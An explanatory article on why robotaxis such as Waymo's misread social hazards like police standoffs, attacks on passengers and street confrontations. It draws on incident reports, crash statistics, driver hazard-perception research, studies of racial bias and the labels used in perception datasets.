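# Why driverless cars struggle with hostile crowds, street fights and other social dangers that human drivers recognise

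## What happens when a driverless car meets a hostile crowd or a police standoff?

A driverless car, or autonomous vehicle (AV), drives itself with nobody at the wheel ready to take over. A robotaxi is a driverless car that carries paying passengers. The largest American operator is Waymo, which began in 2009 as Google's self-driving car project. It opened a driverless taxi service to the public in Phoenix in 2020 and has since expanded to San Francisco, Los Angeles, Austin and other cities. By November 2026 it offered driverless rides in 15 metropolitan areas, according to Potter's *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents*. All the incidents below involve Waymo cars, but Waymo has far more cars on the road than its American rivals, so this is not evidence that the rivals do better.

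Engineers rank automated driving on a scale from SAE International, a professional body for vehicle engineers. Waymo's cars are Level 4, which means the automation can do all the driving without human supervision under certain conditions, according to *Waymo's driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026) from the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a research group funded by American car insurers. The driver-assistance systems widely sold in ordinary cars are Level 2, which means a human has to stay alert and ready to take over at all times. Level 5, a car that can drive itself in all conditions, does not exist yet.

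A driverless car scans the street on every side with cameras, radar and lidar, which measures distance by timing the return of laser pulses. Many times a second, the driving software detects what is there (perception), forecasts how it will move (prediction) and chooses a path (planning). In some newer systems, one large neural network does two or three of these jobs together.

Much of a driverless car's perception is obstacle detection, which means finding and tracking the objects and people around the car and labelling each by type. Driverless cars do this well. They are less good at situational interpretation, which means working out what is happening in the scene as a whole and how to drive in response. Obstacle detection labels four people standing at the kerb as four pedestrians, whether they are waiting for a bus or cornering a fifth person. This weakness matters most for social hazards,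 which are dangers that come from what people are doing or intend to do rather than from an object in the car's path.

Engineers would class most social hazards as "edge cases", meaning situations that are missing from the system's training data or too scarce in it. The name is slightly misleading because these situations can be common in the world, as fights outside bars are. The many kinds of event that are each rare but together frequent are usually called the long tail, or heavy tail. Some developers hope to handle the long tail by adding a vision-language model (VLM), an AI model that takes images or video and answers or reasons in words. A vision-language-action model (VLA) also outputs a driving path or controls.

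Each automated driving system is designed to work within an operational design domain (ODD), a stated set of conditions such as places, weather and road types. When the car cannot or should not continue its trip, it enters a minimal risk condition, a stable state that is usually a stop. It can also request help from remote assistance staff, who usually advise the car rather than steer it. Waymo has about 70 of these staff on duty at any time for a fleet of more than 3,000 cars, according to Axios' *Shooting chaos puts spotlight on Waymo's remote human operators* (2026).

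Robotaxis have got into trouble around hostile or frightened people in two ways. Some have driven into a scene that a human driver would have avoided. Others have correctly stopped for the people around them and then been unable to get away. Perfect judgement about which streets look dangerous would solve the first problem but leave much of the second, because an attacker can walk up to a car waiting at a red light.

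### Driving into the scene

At about 3:40 a.m. on Friday 28 November 2025, a Waymo robotaxi carrying a passenger drove through an arrest scene in downtown Los Angeles, where police had stopped a man after chasing a stolen vehicle. Bystander video spread after it went online the following Monday. According to Police1's *Bystander video shows Waymo obliviously driving through LAPD standoff*, the footage shows the robotaxi turning left at a junction full of police cruisers with their lights and sirens on. It passes a white truck whose driver is lying face down in the street while several officers point guns at him and shout instructions. Officers then direct the robotaxi out, and it slows and signals a right turn while still rolling through the junction.

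The Los Angeles Police Department said its officers blocked off traffic only after the Waymo had come through, El-Bawab, Stone and Looft reported in *Waymo driverless taxi takes passenger into apparent police standoff* (2025). Waymo said the car came to a street blocked by police vehicles, turned instead into an open area where other vehicles were also travelling, and spent no more than 15 seconds in the vicinity. ABC7's *Waymo self-driving taxi takes passenger through active police scene in downtown LA* (2025) places the junction at First Street and Broadway. Both accounts could be true, since police cars may have blocked one arm of the junction before officers closed the others. Nobody was hurt, and the police said the car had not affected their tactics.

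So Waymo is probably right that the car did not drive through a closed road. But a human driver would have been looking at the drawn guns and the man on the asphalt, which are reason enough to stop well short or turn round even if some lanes are open. Waymo describes the scene as if it were a routing problem, with one street blocked and the next one open. Outsiders do not have the car's logs, so they cannot tell whether the software classified the cruisers as a police operation or just as obstacles. If other vehicles really were moving through the same junction, some human drivers made the same choice at the same moment, so the incident is not a simple contrast between people and machines.

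The second case involved a routine traffic break rather than a criminal. In a traffic break, patrol cars slow and hold back traffic so that a crew can clear something from the road ahead. Potter's *A Waymo Robotaxi Tried To Pass Police Cars. It Didn't Go Well* gives the California Highway Patrol's account of the incident, which happened on Friday 6 November 2026 on Interstate 280 in the San Francisco area, while the agency was clearing debris. A Waymo reached the line of stopped cars near John Daly Boulevard, edged towards an opening beside the patrol cars and hesitated. An officer swerved a cruiser into the gap, and the Waymo moved back into its lane. The officers improvised this response, and the agency had no contact with Waymo before or after.

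Press accounts of the incident differ. Woodard's *Waymo Encounters Police Blockade And Speeds Right By* (2026), on the car site Jalopnik, describes the car getting past in its headline, but only trying to in the summary beneath. Barmann (2026), in *Waymos Get Kicked Off California Freeways Again After Viral Incident on I-280*, dates the incident a few days later and describes the car trying to speed past two patrol cars in the fast lane, then trying to get round the one that swerved. The Highway Patrol's version deserves more weight on the outcome, since its officers were there and had no obvious reason to flatter Waymo. In every version, the car treated a deliberate barrier as a gap in traffic. Most drivers who see two patrol cars holding back a whole freeway understand without a sign that nobody is to pass. Barmann wonders whether a Waymo recognises the police at all when their lights are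 off, which can't be determined from the video.

California's Department of Motor Vehicles suspended all of Waymo's driverless freeway driving in the state from 11 November, calling it an "imminent hazard to public safety". It cited this incident and an earlier one in which Waymo cars drove through a construction zone on Highway 101. Waymo then stopped freeway rides in its other markets too. After the construction-zone trouble in May, Waymo had taken its cars off the freeways for about two months and brought them back with new software for such zones, including what it called "advanced scene recognition". The update evidently did not prepare the system for the incident a few months later, which involved a line of patrol cars and a police officer weaving across the lanes.

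One incident had elements of both failures. On 1 March 2026, a gunman killed three people and injured 15 in Austin's nightlife district, according to The Texas Tribune (2026). Waymo confirmed to Axios that one of its cars was on its way to pick up a rider near the shooting (*Waymo robotaxi blocks EMS responding to Austin mass shooting*, 2026). The car tried to make a U-turn and stopped sideways across the road, with an ambulance behind it. A bystander pleaded with it to go. About half a minute into a video of the incident, a police officer reached the car, scanned a code on its side to contact Waymo, got into the driver's seat and drove it into a parking garage. Waymo said the whole episode lasted less than three minutes. The ambulance crew looked for another route, and the ambulance service said patient care was not significantly affected.

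The pickup brought the car to a place that a taxi driver who had a radio and could see crowds running might have refused to enter. The car then could not finish the U-turn that would have got it out. Philip Koopman, an emeritus professor at Carnegie Mellon University who studies the safety of such systems, told Axios that people can "muddle through" a novel and very uncertain situation, and that this is where machine learning is weakest. That seems right about the U-turn. It is less clear that a human driver would have known to stay away, since plenty of people were in the street that night without knowing what had happened.

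### Stopping and being unable to leave

In January 2026 Doug Fulop, a San Francisco technology worker, was riding in a Waymo with two other passengers when a man crossed in front of the car, turned back and began screaming at them. The man punched the windows, tried to lift the car and open its locked doors, and said he wanted to kill them for giving money to a robot. *Trapped! Inside a self-driving car during an anti-robot attack*, a New York Times article reprinted in The Star, describes the incident, and a police report seen by the newspaper supported the account. The passengers phoned the emergency services and Waymo's support line, whose staff said they would not direct the car away while someone was standing close to it. The software does not let riders take the wheel. After about six minutes, bystanders started cheering the man on. He wandered towards them, and the car drove off.

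The three frightened passengers knew they were under attack, and so did the support staff, who according to Waymo stayed on the phone throughout. Software better able to recognise the attack would have given the company no information that the passengers had not already provided. The car stayed where it was because the man was beside it, and it left as soon as he moved.

Sherman Watson's experience in May 2026 was worse. Two men attacked his Waymo late at night in San Francisco's Marina district while he sat in the front passenger seat, and they shattered the windscreen in front of him. It went on for about ten minutes. He could not sound the horn and could not get customer service to move the car, and he thought his life was in danger, according to Barmann (2026), in *Waymo Under Fire For July 4th Traffic Debacle*, who was summarising Watson's account to the San Francisco Chronicle. (The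 debacle of the title is a separate matter: robotaxis stalled in the holiday traffic and made the gridlock worse.)

Other cases have been milder. In 2024 two men stood in front of a Waymo in San Francisco and harassed its passenger, Amina Green, while the car idled. The same year a man in the city tried to cover the sensors of a stopped robotaxi carrying passengers. Gazetteer SF describes a video, shot from inside a Waymo at a red light, in which a man tries the door handle, knocks on the window, takes out a knife and waves it, then shrugs and walks off. The cars stop for people who are close by, so anyone who knows this can keep one from moving by standing near it.

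A taxi driver would probably have pulled away from Fulop's attacker in the first few seconds, but some passengers feel safer without a driver. Five men on electric bikes surrounded a Waymo carrying Anders Sorman-Nilsson, a technology author and speaker, in Los Angeles. They banged on the windows and demanded that he open up, then gave up after about five minutes. He told the New York Times that he had felt safe inside. A human driver might have panicked, made things worse or told him to hand over his wallet, and the car's cameras were recording the men throughout. Green also still felt safer in a Waymo than with ride-hailing drivers, some of whom had watched YouTube at the wheel.

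Sorman-Nilsson's argument is stronger than it first sounds, because human drivers do escalate quarrels and some are themselves the threat. But it depends on the doors and windows holding until the attackers lose interest. His held, but Watson's windscreen did not, and Fulop believed that his attacker would have broken through if he had kept hitting one window instead of moving between them. Locked doors protect well against a bluff or a hasty robbery, but they delay a determined attacker by only a few minutes, and a car that cannot leave has no good way to use that time.

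Larger crowds have destroyed cars. During Lunar New Year celebrations in San Francisco's Chinatown in February 2024, a crowd surrounded a Waymo, broke its windows and burned it out by setting off fireworks inside, as Mollman reported in *Videos show San Francisco crowd destroying Waymo robotaxi* (2024). In January 2025, another crowd wrecked a Waymo in Beverly Grove, Los Angeles. That June, during unrest in downtown Los Angeles, people covered several Waymos in graffiti and set them on fire, and the company then suspended service in the affected areas, according to CarExpert.

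Some crowds stop a robotaxi without wanting to burn it. Gizmodo describes dozens of people gathering around three immobilised Waymos in San Francisco at about two in the morning, sitting on the cars and doing backflips off them to cheers. The cars were empty and took no visible damage. The first minute or two must have looked much like the start of the Chinatown fire, and a human driver would also have had to guess whether the crowd would turn destructive.

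### Fights and shootings

None of the coverage of these incidents describes a driverless car driving into a gang fight or an ongoing gun battle. The Austin incident comes close, since the car arrived near a mass shooting and got in the way of the response. So does a shooting in Santa Monica, California, late on Sunday 22 June 2025, which Hall reported the next morning in *Two children shot while riding in Waymo taxi downtown* (2025). CBS News' *2 juveniles wounded during shooting involving Waymo in Santa Monica* reports that someone fired several times at a Waymo stopped at a junction near Second Street and Broadway. The shots hit one young rider in the arm and another in the torso, but neither injury was life-threatening.

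The police called the shooting a targeted attack. Fox 11 Los Angeles' *2 juveniles shot in Waymo vehicle in Santa Monica* reports that the victims had argued with the alleged gunman earlier that evening. The car had therefore not driven into an unrelated fight, and the gunman might well have attacked the passengers in an ordinary taxi too.

The absence of a reported gang-fight case is weak evidence that none has happened. These stories reached the press because a passenger complained or a bystander filmed the incident. If an empty robotaxi drove past a fight and nobody filmed it, there would be no public record unless the car hit someone.

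### Why nobody can say how often this happens

There is no public count of robotaxis that enter police scenes or of trapped passengers, because the reporting rules cover crashes. Since 2014, California has required companies that test self-driving cars on public roads to report any crash that causes death, injury or property damage. The federal road-safety regulator, the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration, has had a similar rule since 2021. A car that drives past an arrest without touching anyone, or stands still while a man shouts threats through the glass, has not crashed, so these rules don't cover it. An attack that breaks a window might appear in a crash report, but nobody counts such attacks separately. Companies also don't have to report how many miles they drive, and only Waymo does, so even a full list of incidents would not be enough to calculate a rate for the others.

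Police records are little help in counting these attacks. San Francisco's police classified the attack on Watson as "malicious mischief", a label that nobody looking for assaults on robotaxi passengers would think to search for. Waymo refused Watson's request for the car's video of the attack. The nearest thing to a public log comes from Austin, where officials have listed 230 problems with self-driving cars since 2023, according to The Texas Tribune. The log covers only that city and mixes many kinds of incident, including collisions, near misses, blocked traffic and cars that ignored police officers' directions.

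The remaining evidence is the filmed cases, which are a skewed sample. They over-represent spectacular incidents, they come mostly from San Francisco and Los Angeles, and there is no comparable set of videos of human drivers. Passenger video of the Interstate 280 incident drew more than 3.3 million views, whereas a person who tried the same thing in a family car would have got a ticket and no public attention. Katherine Barna, a Waymo spokesperson, called the attack on Fulop a "rare occurrence". Since the company carried passengers on 15 million trips in 2025, she is very likely right that an attack on any single ride is rare, but only Waymo can work out how rare.

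### The crash record

The evidence on ordinary collisions is much better, and it favours the cars. *Rise of the machines*, an IIHS study by Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger (2026), compared Waymo's driverless cars with human drivers in the same areas and years. Companies must report scrapes that a person would never mention to the police, so the researchers read the written accounts of crashes from 2021 to 2024 and judged whether a reasonable person would have reported each one. Only 22 per cent of 736 crashes on public roads met that standard, and 64 of those involved a Waymo with no human supervising it.

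Teoh and colleagues found that over about 50 million driverless miles, Waymo's cars had 68 per cent fewer crashes per mile than human drivers and 81 per cent fewer injury crashes. They had 76 per cent fewer crashes in Phoenix, 71 per cent fewer in Los Angeles and 35 per cent fewer in San Francisco, but 4 per cent more in Austin, where the sample was small. Waymo's cars also ran into the back of another vehicle 91 per cent less often than human drivers did.

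Waymo's own figures cover more driving, with 271.3 million miles travelled without a human driver up to June 2026. Waymo calculates that its cars had 95 per cent fewer crashes involving a serious injury or death than average human drivers would have had over the same distance in the same cities, or about 3 crashes instead of an expected 58. It also calculates that they had 93 per cent fewer crashes that injured a pedestrian.

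| Source | Driverless miles | Measure | Difference from human drivers |
|---|---|---|---|
| IIHS, 2021–2024 | about 50 million | Crashes a person would report to police | 68% fewer |
| IIHS, 2021–2024 | about 50 million | Crashes with an injury | 81% fewer |
| Waymo, to June 2026 | 271.3 million | Crashes with an injury | 82% fewer |
| Waymo, to June 2026 | 271.3 million | Crashes with a serious injury or death | 95% fewer |

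Both comparisons have limits. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) points out that Waymo ran no driverless cars on freeways during the IIHS study period, and that freeways account for 22 per cent of human drivers' police-reported crashes. Robotaxis also often drive empty, so there are fewer people on board who could be injured. Waymo's own comparison covers only surface streets and uses a method the company chose, though it publishes the data so that others can check it. Still, the IIHS, an insurers' institute, and Waymo reached nearly the same figure for injury crashes using different methods, and only a very large error would reverse a gap of that size.

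A low crash rate is consistent with the incidents above. In the published accounts, the Waymo hit nobody at the Los Angeles arrest, in the traffic break or on Fulop's ride, so these incidents did not raise the crash rate. Watson's ten minutes behind a breaking windscreen do not count as a collision either. The low rate of pedestrian injuries suggests that the cars usually detect the people in front of them, so a failure to detect them is unlikely to explain the incidents.

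### A street at night

In a hypothetical case, a robotaxi with one passenger is travelling along a city street at night at 40 kilometres an hour. Sixty metres ahead, two groups of men face each other at the side of the road. One man is holding a baseball bat low against his leg, but nobody has swung at anybody. A car coming the other way brakes, stops for a moment and reverses back up the street. There are no police, cones or flashing lights, and the robotaxi's lane is clear.

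At that speed the robotaxi will be level with the men in a little over five seconds. Its sensors detect all of them and the oncoming car, and none of them is in its path. Any danger here is purely a social hazard, and there may be none. The men could be friends arguing on the way home from a game, and the other driver may have missed a turning.

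## How do human drivers read a street as dangerous, and how often are they wrong?

A human driver approaching the same two groups of men would have to decide fast. At 40 kilometres an hour, a car covers about 11 metres every second and needs about 18 metres to stop under ordinary braking. A driver who notices the men at 60 metres and wants to stop 20 metres short of them therefore has about two seconds before braking. That is too little time to work out who the men are or what they are quarrelling about. A driver who turns round probably slows down first because the street looks wrong, then looks harder, and only then decides to turn.

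The clues come from the men's bodies, from the other driver, and from what the approaching driver knows about the place and the hour.

| Clue | Where it comes from | Harmless explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Two groups of men stand facing each other | Bodies | They are friends having an argument |
| One man holds a bat low against his leg | Bodies | He is carrying it home from a game |
| An oncoming car brakes, stops and reverses away | Another driver's reaction | The driver missed a turning |
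| It is late, and few people play baseball at this hour | Knowledge of place and hour | A floodlit pitch nearby has just closed |

None of these clues proves much by itself. The reversing car is probably the best, because its driver was coming from the other side, may have seen something this driver can't, and made an effort to leave. The hour matters mostly because it changes what the bat means, since a bat beside a park at four in the afternoon would seem ordinary.

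Drivers routinely read strangers' intentions in ordinary traffic. *Joint Attention in Driver-Pedestrian Interaction* (Rasouli and Tsotsos, 2018) describes how pedestrians who are about to cross often catch a driver's eye or wait for a signal. Both sides rely on informal rules as well as traffic law. Most research on how drivers foresee trouble concerns everyday encounters like these.

### Predicting what happens next

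Psychologists call the skill hazard perception. Mark Horswill, a leading researcher on it, and his colleagues define it as the ability to predict dangerous situations on the road. *Exploring hazard anticipation and stress while driving* describes it as the only driving skill that researchers have consistently linked to crashes.

Learner drivers in Britain have had to pass a test of how well they spot hazards since 2002. They watch clips from a driver's point of view and press a button when they see a hazard developing, such as a parked car starting to indicate. The earlier they press within a set window, the more points they get. Crundall, in *Hazard prediction discriminates between novice and experienced drivers*, objects that a learner can press at the right moment for the wrong reason and get full marks. A slow press is also hard to interpret, since the learner may have missed the hazard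 or may have seen it and thought it minor.

Crundall, a psychologist at Nottingham Trent University, showed drivers a film that cut to black just before a hazard appeared. They had to name the hazard's source, say where it was and predict what would happen next. Earlier researchers who froze the last frame instead of blacking out the screen found no difference between experienced and inexperienced drivers, presumably because anyone can find the danger in a still picture given enough time.

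In the first of Crundall's three experiments, 15 novices who had passed their driving test about two years earlier scored 54 per cent on average, while 15 drivers with nearly four years' experience scored 78 per cent.

The second experiment, with 42 drivers, varied when the screen went black. Drivers scored 88 per cent when the film ran right up to the hazard, 79 per cent when it ended about 0.8 seconds earlier, and 57 per cent when it ended about 1.25 seconds earlier. Their scores fell this far even though they were sitting still and only had to look for hazards. The experienced drivers again did better, scoring 80 per cent to the novices' 70, but the novices were just as confident in their answers.

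The third experiment compared two kinds of hazard. Drivers can foresee a behavioural hazard from what someone is already visibly doing, as in a clip where some friends push a girl into the road. An environmental hazard is hidden, so drivers have to infer it from the surroundings, as when a pedestrian steps out from behind a parked bus. Drivers scored 80 per cent on the behavioural hazards and 61 per cent on the environmental ones. Experienced drivers did about equally well on both, but novices did much worse on the environmental ones. The gap between the two groups on behavioural hazards was only borderline significant.

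This is encouraging in the case of the night street, where the men are in plain view. It suggests that people already have most of their ability to read others when they learn to drive, and that driving mainly teaches them about places. That makes sense, since they have watched other people since infancy but had little reason to worry about parked buses before they drove. But the groups were small and made up of students, and the "experienced" drivers in the third experiment had held a licence for about three and a half years. A taxi driver who has worked nights for twenty years might also have learned a good deal about reading people from the job.

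Other studies support Crundall's decision to test prediction separately from reaction time. *A comparison of hazard perception and hazard prediction tests* reports that the traditional timed test failed to tell experienced drivers from inexperienced ones in a study of more than 300 drivers in China, Spain and the UK. *An online hazard prediction test* reports that experienced drivers were better than novices at choosing what would happen next, provided they had first recognised that the clip contained a hazard.

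Drivers who spot a hazard also don't always act on it. According to *Effects of hazard types on drivers' risk rating and hazard response*, many studies have found that young novices notice hazards about as quickly as experienced drivers, while others have found that they take longer to respond once they have noticed. *What happens when drivers face hazards on the road?* (Ventsislavova, Gugliotta and colleagues, 2016) compared drivers who had committed traffic offences with drivers who had not. The offenders were just as good at identifying the hazards and predicting what would happen next, but fewer of them said they would brake gradually or take other evasive action.

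### Judging strangers from a distance

All these tests are about collisions. Crundall told participants that a hazard was something that could raise the risk of a crash unless the driver braked or steered. By that definition, two men beating up a third on the pavement are not a hazard unless the fight moves into the road. Research on computer vision has the same focus. *What Demands Attention in Urban Street Scenes?* (Huang, Berrio and colleagues, 2025), a survey of 78 road-scene datasets, lists crime among the events that deserve a car's attention but defines risk as the chance of an accident. Any estimate of how well drivers can foresee an assault therefore has to rely on research done away from the road.

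Some of that research concerns how quickly people take in the gist of a scene, meaning its general kind and main content. In 1996 the neuroscientist Simon Thorpe and colleagues showed people photographs for 20 milliseconds each and asked whether they contained an animal. People were right about 94 per cent of the time, and their brain activity began to differ between photographs with and without animals after about 150 milliseconds. An animal is easier to recognise than a quarrel, and the photographs did not show dark streets. Still, two seconds should be plenty of time to see that there are men by the road and that one is holding something.

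It is harder to tell what the men are about to do, but their movements help. In many experiments, people have recognised anger in a figure shown only as moving dots marking the joints. The figures are usually actors trying to look angry, though, whereas a man about to hit someone may be trying to hide his anger. A driver can also learn from a crowd as a whole. If everyone is hurrying the same way and glancing back, they are probably getting away from something.

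The experiment closest to the night street used footage from security cameras. The psychologist Tom Troscianko and colleagues showed 100 clips from British towns to 50 professional observers and 50 untrained people, and published the results in 2004. Eighteen clips led up to a fight or to vandalism, another 18 looked very similar but ended peacefully, and the other 64 were ordinary street scenes. The viewers could tell the clips that led to trouble from the rest, including the lookalikes, and gestures and body position were especially useful. The professionals did about as well as the untrained viewers, which fits Crundall's finding that novices are nearly as good as experienced drivers at hazards they can foresee from behaviour. Unlike drivers, however, the viewers had a steady picture and didn't have to control a car.

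Trouble was also far more common in Troscianko's clips than it is on a real street, and the rarer trouble is, the larger the share of a driver's alarms that are false. Suppose a driver passes 10,000 groups of people at night, 10 of which are about to fight, and recognises 9 of those 10 but wrongly suspects 5 per cent of the harmless groups. These numbers are invented, and they assume a fairly accurate driver. The driver would raise 9 correct alarms and about 500 false ones, so about 98 per cent of the alarms would be false.

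A driver like that may still be acting sensibly. Each false alarm means a detour of a minute or two, and driving into a fight could be far worse. Real error rates would be hard to collect because a driver who turns back rarely finds out what would have happened otherwise. For the same reason, experience does little to correct people who see danger everywhere. They turn back, nothing happens, and they conclude that turning back was wise.

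### Slowing down before knowing why

Drivers can react to an odd scene before they work out what is odd about it. In *Edge Cases and the Long Tail of Safety*, Koopman describes seeing a person at the side of the road and a dog in the middle, with room to drive between them. He slowed down because something felt risky, then noticed that the dog was standing on its hind legs, straining against a cable leash he couldn't see. If he had driven through the gap, the car would have caught the leash and dragged the dog, and possibly its owner, along the road.

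That scene contained only ordinary things: a person, a dog and an open stretch of road, with nothing visible in the car's way. The dog's posture alerted Koopman, as it made no sense unless something was holding the dog back. He worked this out only after braking, so he could not have given it as his reason at the time.

Koopman argues that people get through unfamiliar situations partly by noticing that something doesn't feel right and reducing their exposure to risk while they think. On the night street, a driver who slows from 40 kilometres an hour to 20 when the men are 60 metres away has nearly eleven seconds before reaching them instead of about five and a half. In that time the driver may see that the bat is an umbrella, or the other car's driver may wave a warning. Slowing also leaves the driver the option of turning round.

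This is one anecdote, told by the person who was right. People remember the time a vague unease saved a dog and forget the many times they slowed for nothing. But even if the feeling is unreliable, slowing down still makes sense when it does little harm, which is usually the case on a quiet city street, though much less so on a freeway with a lorry behind.

### Race and false alarms

False alarms do little harm only as long as the driver does nothing worse than slow down or turn round. *Between Privilege and Oppression*, a study of how young people in the Washington area get about, recounts the killing of Trayvon Martin in Sanford, Florida, in February 2012. A neighbourhood-watch volunteer patrolling in his car reported Martin, a 17-year-old Black boy walking back from a shop with sweets and a drink, to the police as a "suspicious person". The dispatcher told the volunteer to stay in his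 vehicle, but he followed the boy and shot him dead.

There is evidence beyond this one case that race affects how dangerous a place seems. In 2001 the sociologists Lincoln Quillian and Devah Pager compared residents' impressions of crime with crime rates in Chicago, Seattle and Baltimore. People thought their neighbourhoods had more crime where more young Black men lived, even after the researchers accounted for actual crime rates. A driver who feels uneasy in a certain part of town may be reacting to the race of the people who live there.

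Race can also affect what people think they see in someone's hand. The psychologist Keith Payne published the first weapon-identification experiments in 2001. A Black or white man's face appeared briefly on a screen, followed by a picture of a gun or a hand tool, and participants had to say which it was. In one version, they had half a second to answer and got 29 per cent of trials wrong, according to a summary on InThinking, a website for teachers. They mistook tools for guns more often after seeing a Black face than after a white one.

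Payne and two colleagues (2002) noted that the difference appeared mainly when people had to answer quickly. In a later study, people who had enough time could almost always tell whether they had seen a gun or a tool, according to Ohio State University's *Whites more likely to misidentify tools as guns*.

The basic result has held up well. Laukenmann (2023), in *The Influence of Race on Weapon Identification*, cites an analysis that pooled 30 studies and found an average effect of 0.46 standard deviations, which is small to medium by the usual conventions. Laukenmann also sets out a simple model that helps to explain why time matters. Let *C* be the probability that someone correctly identifies the object by looking at it carefully, and let *A* be the probability that they answer "gun" when this fails. Then:

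- Chance of calling a tool a gun = (1 − *C*) × *A*
- Chance of calling a gun a gun = *C* + (1 − *C*) × *A*

In most of the studies Laukenmann reviews, the race of the face changes *A* but not *C*. As a made-up example, suppose *C* is 0.4 under time pressure, and *A* is 0.6 after a Black face and 0.5 after a white one. People then mistake tools for guns 36 per cent of the time after Black faces and 30 per cent of the time after white ones. If extra time raises *C* to 0.95, the figures fall to 3 per cent and 2.5 per cent because people rarely rely on the stereotype, even though it is as strong as before.

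Laukenmann reports that participants showed more bias when researchers told them not to use the race of the face. Planning to think "safe" on seeing a Black face reduced the bias. The bias was stronger when the Black faces were angry and disappeared when they were happy.

Seeing a face and a tool on a screen is very different from seeing a street at night, but both the task and the driver's problem involve identifying an object in a stranger's hand with very little time. The task probably understates the difficulty, because the participants didn't have to pick out the object in the dark from a moving car.

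Evidence from real roads is more mixed. For *Racial Bias in Driver Yielding Behavior at Crosswalks* (2014), Goddard, Kahn and Adkins sent three Black and three white men to a crossing in downtown Portland, Oregon. The men were all in their twenties, had similar builds and wore the same clothes. Each stood at the kerb and waited for a driver to stop. Over 88 attempts, an average of 2.0 cars passed the Black men before one stopped, compared with 1.0 for the white men. The Black men waited 9.8 seconds on average and the white men 7.4. The first driver to arrive was not significantly less likely to stop for a Black man, so most of the difference came from the cars behind. Goddard and colleagues suggest that these drivers may have copied the car in front.

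A larger study did not reproduce the main findings but found other differences. *Racial Bias in Drivers' Yielding Behavior at Crosswalks* (Kahn, McMahon and colleagues, 2017) analysed 728 crossings by men and women at another Portland junction, before and after the city painted a crossing there. Before the change, drivers seldom stopped for anyone. Afterwards, a driver stopped in 97 per cent of attempts, and Black and white pedestrians waited about equally long. But the first car stopped for white pedestrians 59 per cent of the time and for Black pedestrians 49 per cent. Drivers who stopped went past the stop line 71 per cent of the time for Black men and 48 per cent for white men.

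Studies that measure several outcomes sometimes find a difference in one of them by chance. The gap at the stop line is probably too large to be explained this way. However, only three Black men and three white men took part after the crossing was painted, so the way one of them stood at the kerb could have affected the result.

Courtney Coughenour of the University of Nevada, Las Vegas (UNLV) led a similar study, *Examining racial bias as a potential factor in pedestrian crashes* (2017), in which one Black and one white woman crossed roads in a richer and a poorer part of the city. In the richer area, drivers were less likely to yield to the Black woman when she was already in the road. UNLV reported no significant difference in the poorer area. The richer area also had a higher speed limit, and with only one woman of each race, the researchers could not separate the effect of race from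 other differences between the women.

The crossing studies suggest that race can affect drivers' quick decisions, but even if that bias is real, it isn't evidence that drivers were afraid. Stopping for someone at the kerb is mostly a courtesy, and a driver who doesn't stop may be rude, distracted or following the car ahead. The habit of stopping closer to Black pedestrians doesn't look much like fear either. The weapon experiments and Quillian and Pager's work are better evidence that people see threats that aren't there.

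### What is worth copying

The useful part of the human skill is reading what people are doing. Two groups squaring up to each other, a bat held ready and another driver backing away are all evidence of what may happen in the next few seconds, and they would mean much the same whoever was involved. A reasonable test for prejudice is whether a driver who turns round for one group of men would carry on past men of a different race who were standing and moving in exactly the same way.

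Drivers' knowledge of a place is most useful when it concerns what is happening tonight, for example that a bar closes at two or that a football match has just finished. A neighbourhood's reputation is much weaker evidence. Even an accurate crime rate can't help a driver tell the bad night on a street from the hundreds when nothing happens, because the rate is the same on all of them. Reputations are also often inaccurate, and Quillian and Pager's results suggest that the errors are racially biased. An AI model that learned from drivers' choices about which streets to avoid could learn this bias along with the useful knowledge.

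Paying attention to behaviour doesn't remove the problem completely, because race can influence whether someone sees a bat or an umbrella. This is another reason to slow down early, as Koopman does. It gives a driver more time to look, and Payne's participants made far fewer mistakes when they had time. Slowing down also does little harm if the men at the roadside turn out to be friends on their way home.

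## Why does detecting every person not tell the car what is going on?

Even if the robotaxi on the night street detects everyone and measures their positions and speeds without error, it may still drive straight on, because the later steps of its software work mainly with those measurements, and a quarrel barely shows up in them.

The problem is clearest in software that handles perception, prediction and planning as separate steps. Newer systems merge these steps, which changes the problem but doesn't solve it.

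### Perception gives each man a box and a label

The car's perception software draws a box around each man, with a position, a size and a direction, and follows it from frame to frame to work out his speed. It gives the man holding the bat and the man he is facing the same label, "pedestrian".

Companies don't publish their cars' full lists of labels, but some release datasets for training and testing this kind of software. Waymo's public dataset has boxes for vehicles, pedestrians, cyclists and signs, though the part for research on movement has only the first three. A finer set of labels sorts the pixels of 100,000 camera images into 28 classes, including birds, construction cones and a "Pedestrian Object" class that might cover the bat. For some pedestrians, the dataset also marks 14 points on the body, from nose to ankle. Those points would show a raised arm, but no label separates a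 wave from a threat. Waymo says the dataset does not reflect the full capabilities of its systems, so its cars may well record more.

The other dataset researchers use most is nuScenes, which the company now called Motional recorded in Boston and Singapore. *nuScenes Revisited* (Fong, Liong and colleagues, 2025) explains how it was built. Annotators labelled two frames per second, putting each object in one of 23 classes and noting its visibility, activity and pose. A man could swing a bat between two labelled frames. The makers also blurred faces for privacy, so a model that learns from these images can't learn much from an angry expression.

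One of the 23 classes is "police officer", which has only 727 boxes against 208,240 for adult pedestrians, according to the *data card nuScenes*. For the dataset's public detection contest, the makers merged officers, construction workers, children and other adults into a single "pedestrian" class and left out police vehicles and ambulances, as the supplement to *nuScenes* (2020) sets out. This was sensible because some classes had only a handful of examples, but it meant that a detector could win the contest without being able to tell a police officer from a child. The roboticist Rodney Brooks warned about this kind of gap early on, arguing in *Edge Cases For Self Driving Cars* that a car should work out whether a person signalling to it has authority, is being polite or means harm.

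Researchers can label behaviour in more detail. *Pedestrian Intention and Trajectory Prediction in Unstructured Traffic Using IDD-PeD* (2025) describes a dataset with labels for hand gestures, looking over the shoulder and weaving through traffic. PedAnalyze's *Pedestrian Behavior Tags* has tags for making aggressive gestures at the vehicle, assaulting it, climbing onto its bonnet and showing agitation. But most of the hostile tags describe what someone does to the car, and none covers people attacking each other.

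| Label set | The man with the bat | A police officer | Two groups squaring up |
|---|---|---|---|
| Waymo's public boxes | Pedestrian | Pedestrian | No label |
| nuScenes, all 23 classes | Adult | Police officer | No label |
| nuScenes, detection contest | Pedestrian | Pedestrian | No label |
| PedAnalyze | Perhaps "Agitated" | No tag | No tag |

The last column is empty partly because each box describes one person, while a confrontation happens between people. A program can work out from the data how far apart the men are and how they face each other, but the same distances and angles would fit friends sharing a joke. Other groups have started to fill in some of what is missing. Waymo's download page now lists two additions to its data. One has labels for actions, and the other has about 3 million questions and answers, some of which concern road users' interactions and intentions. Software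 wrote the answers in the current version of the question-and-answer set.
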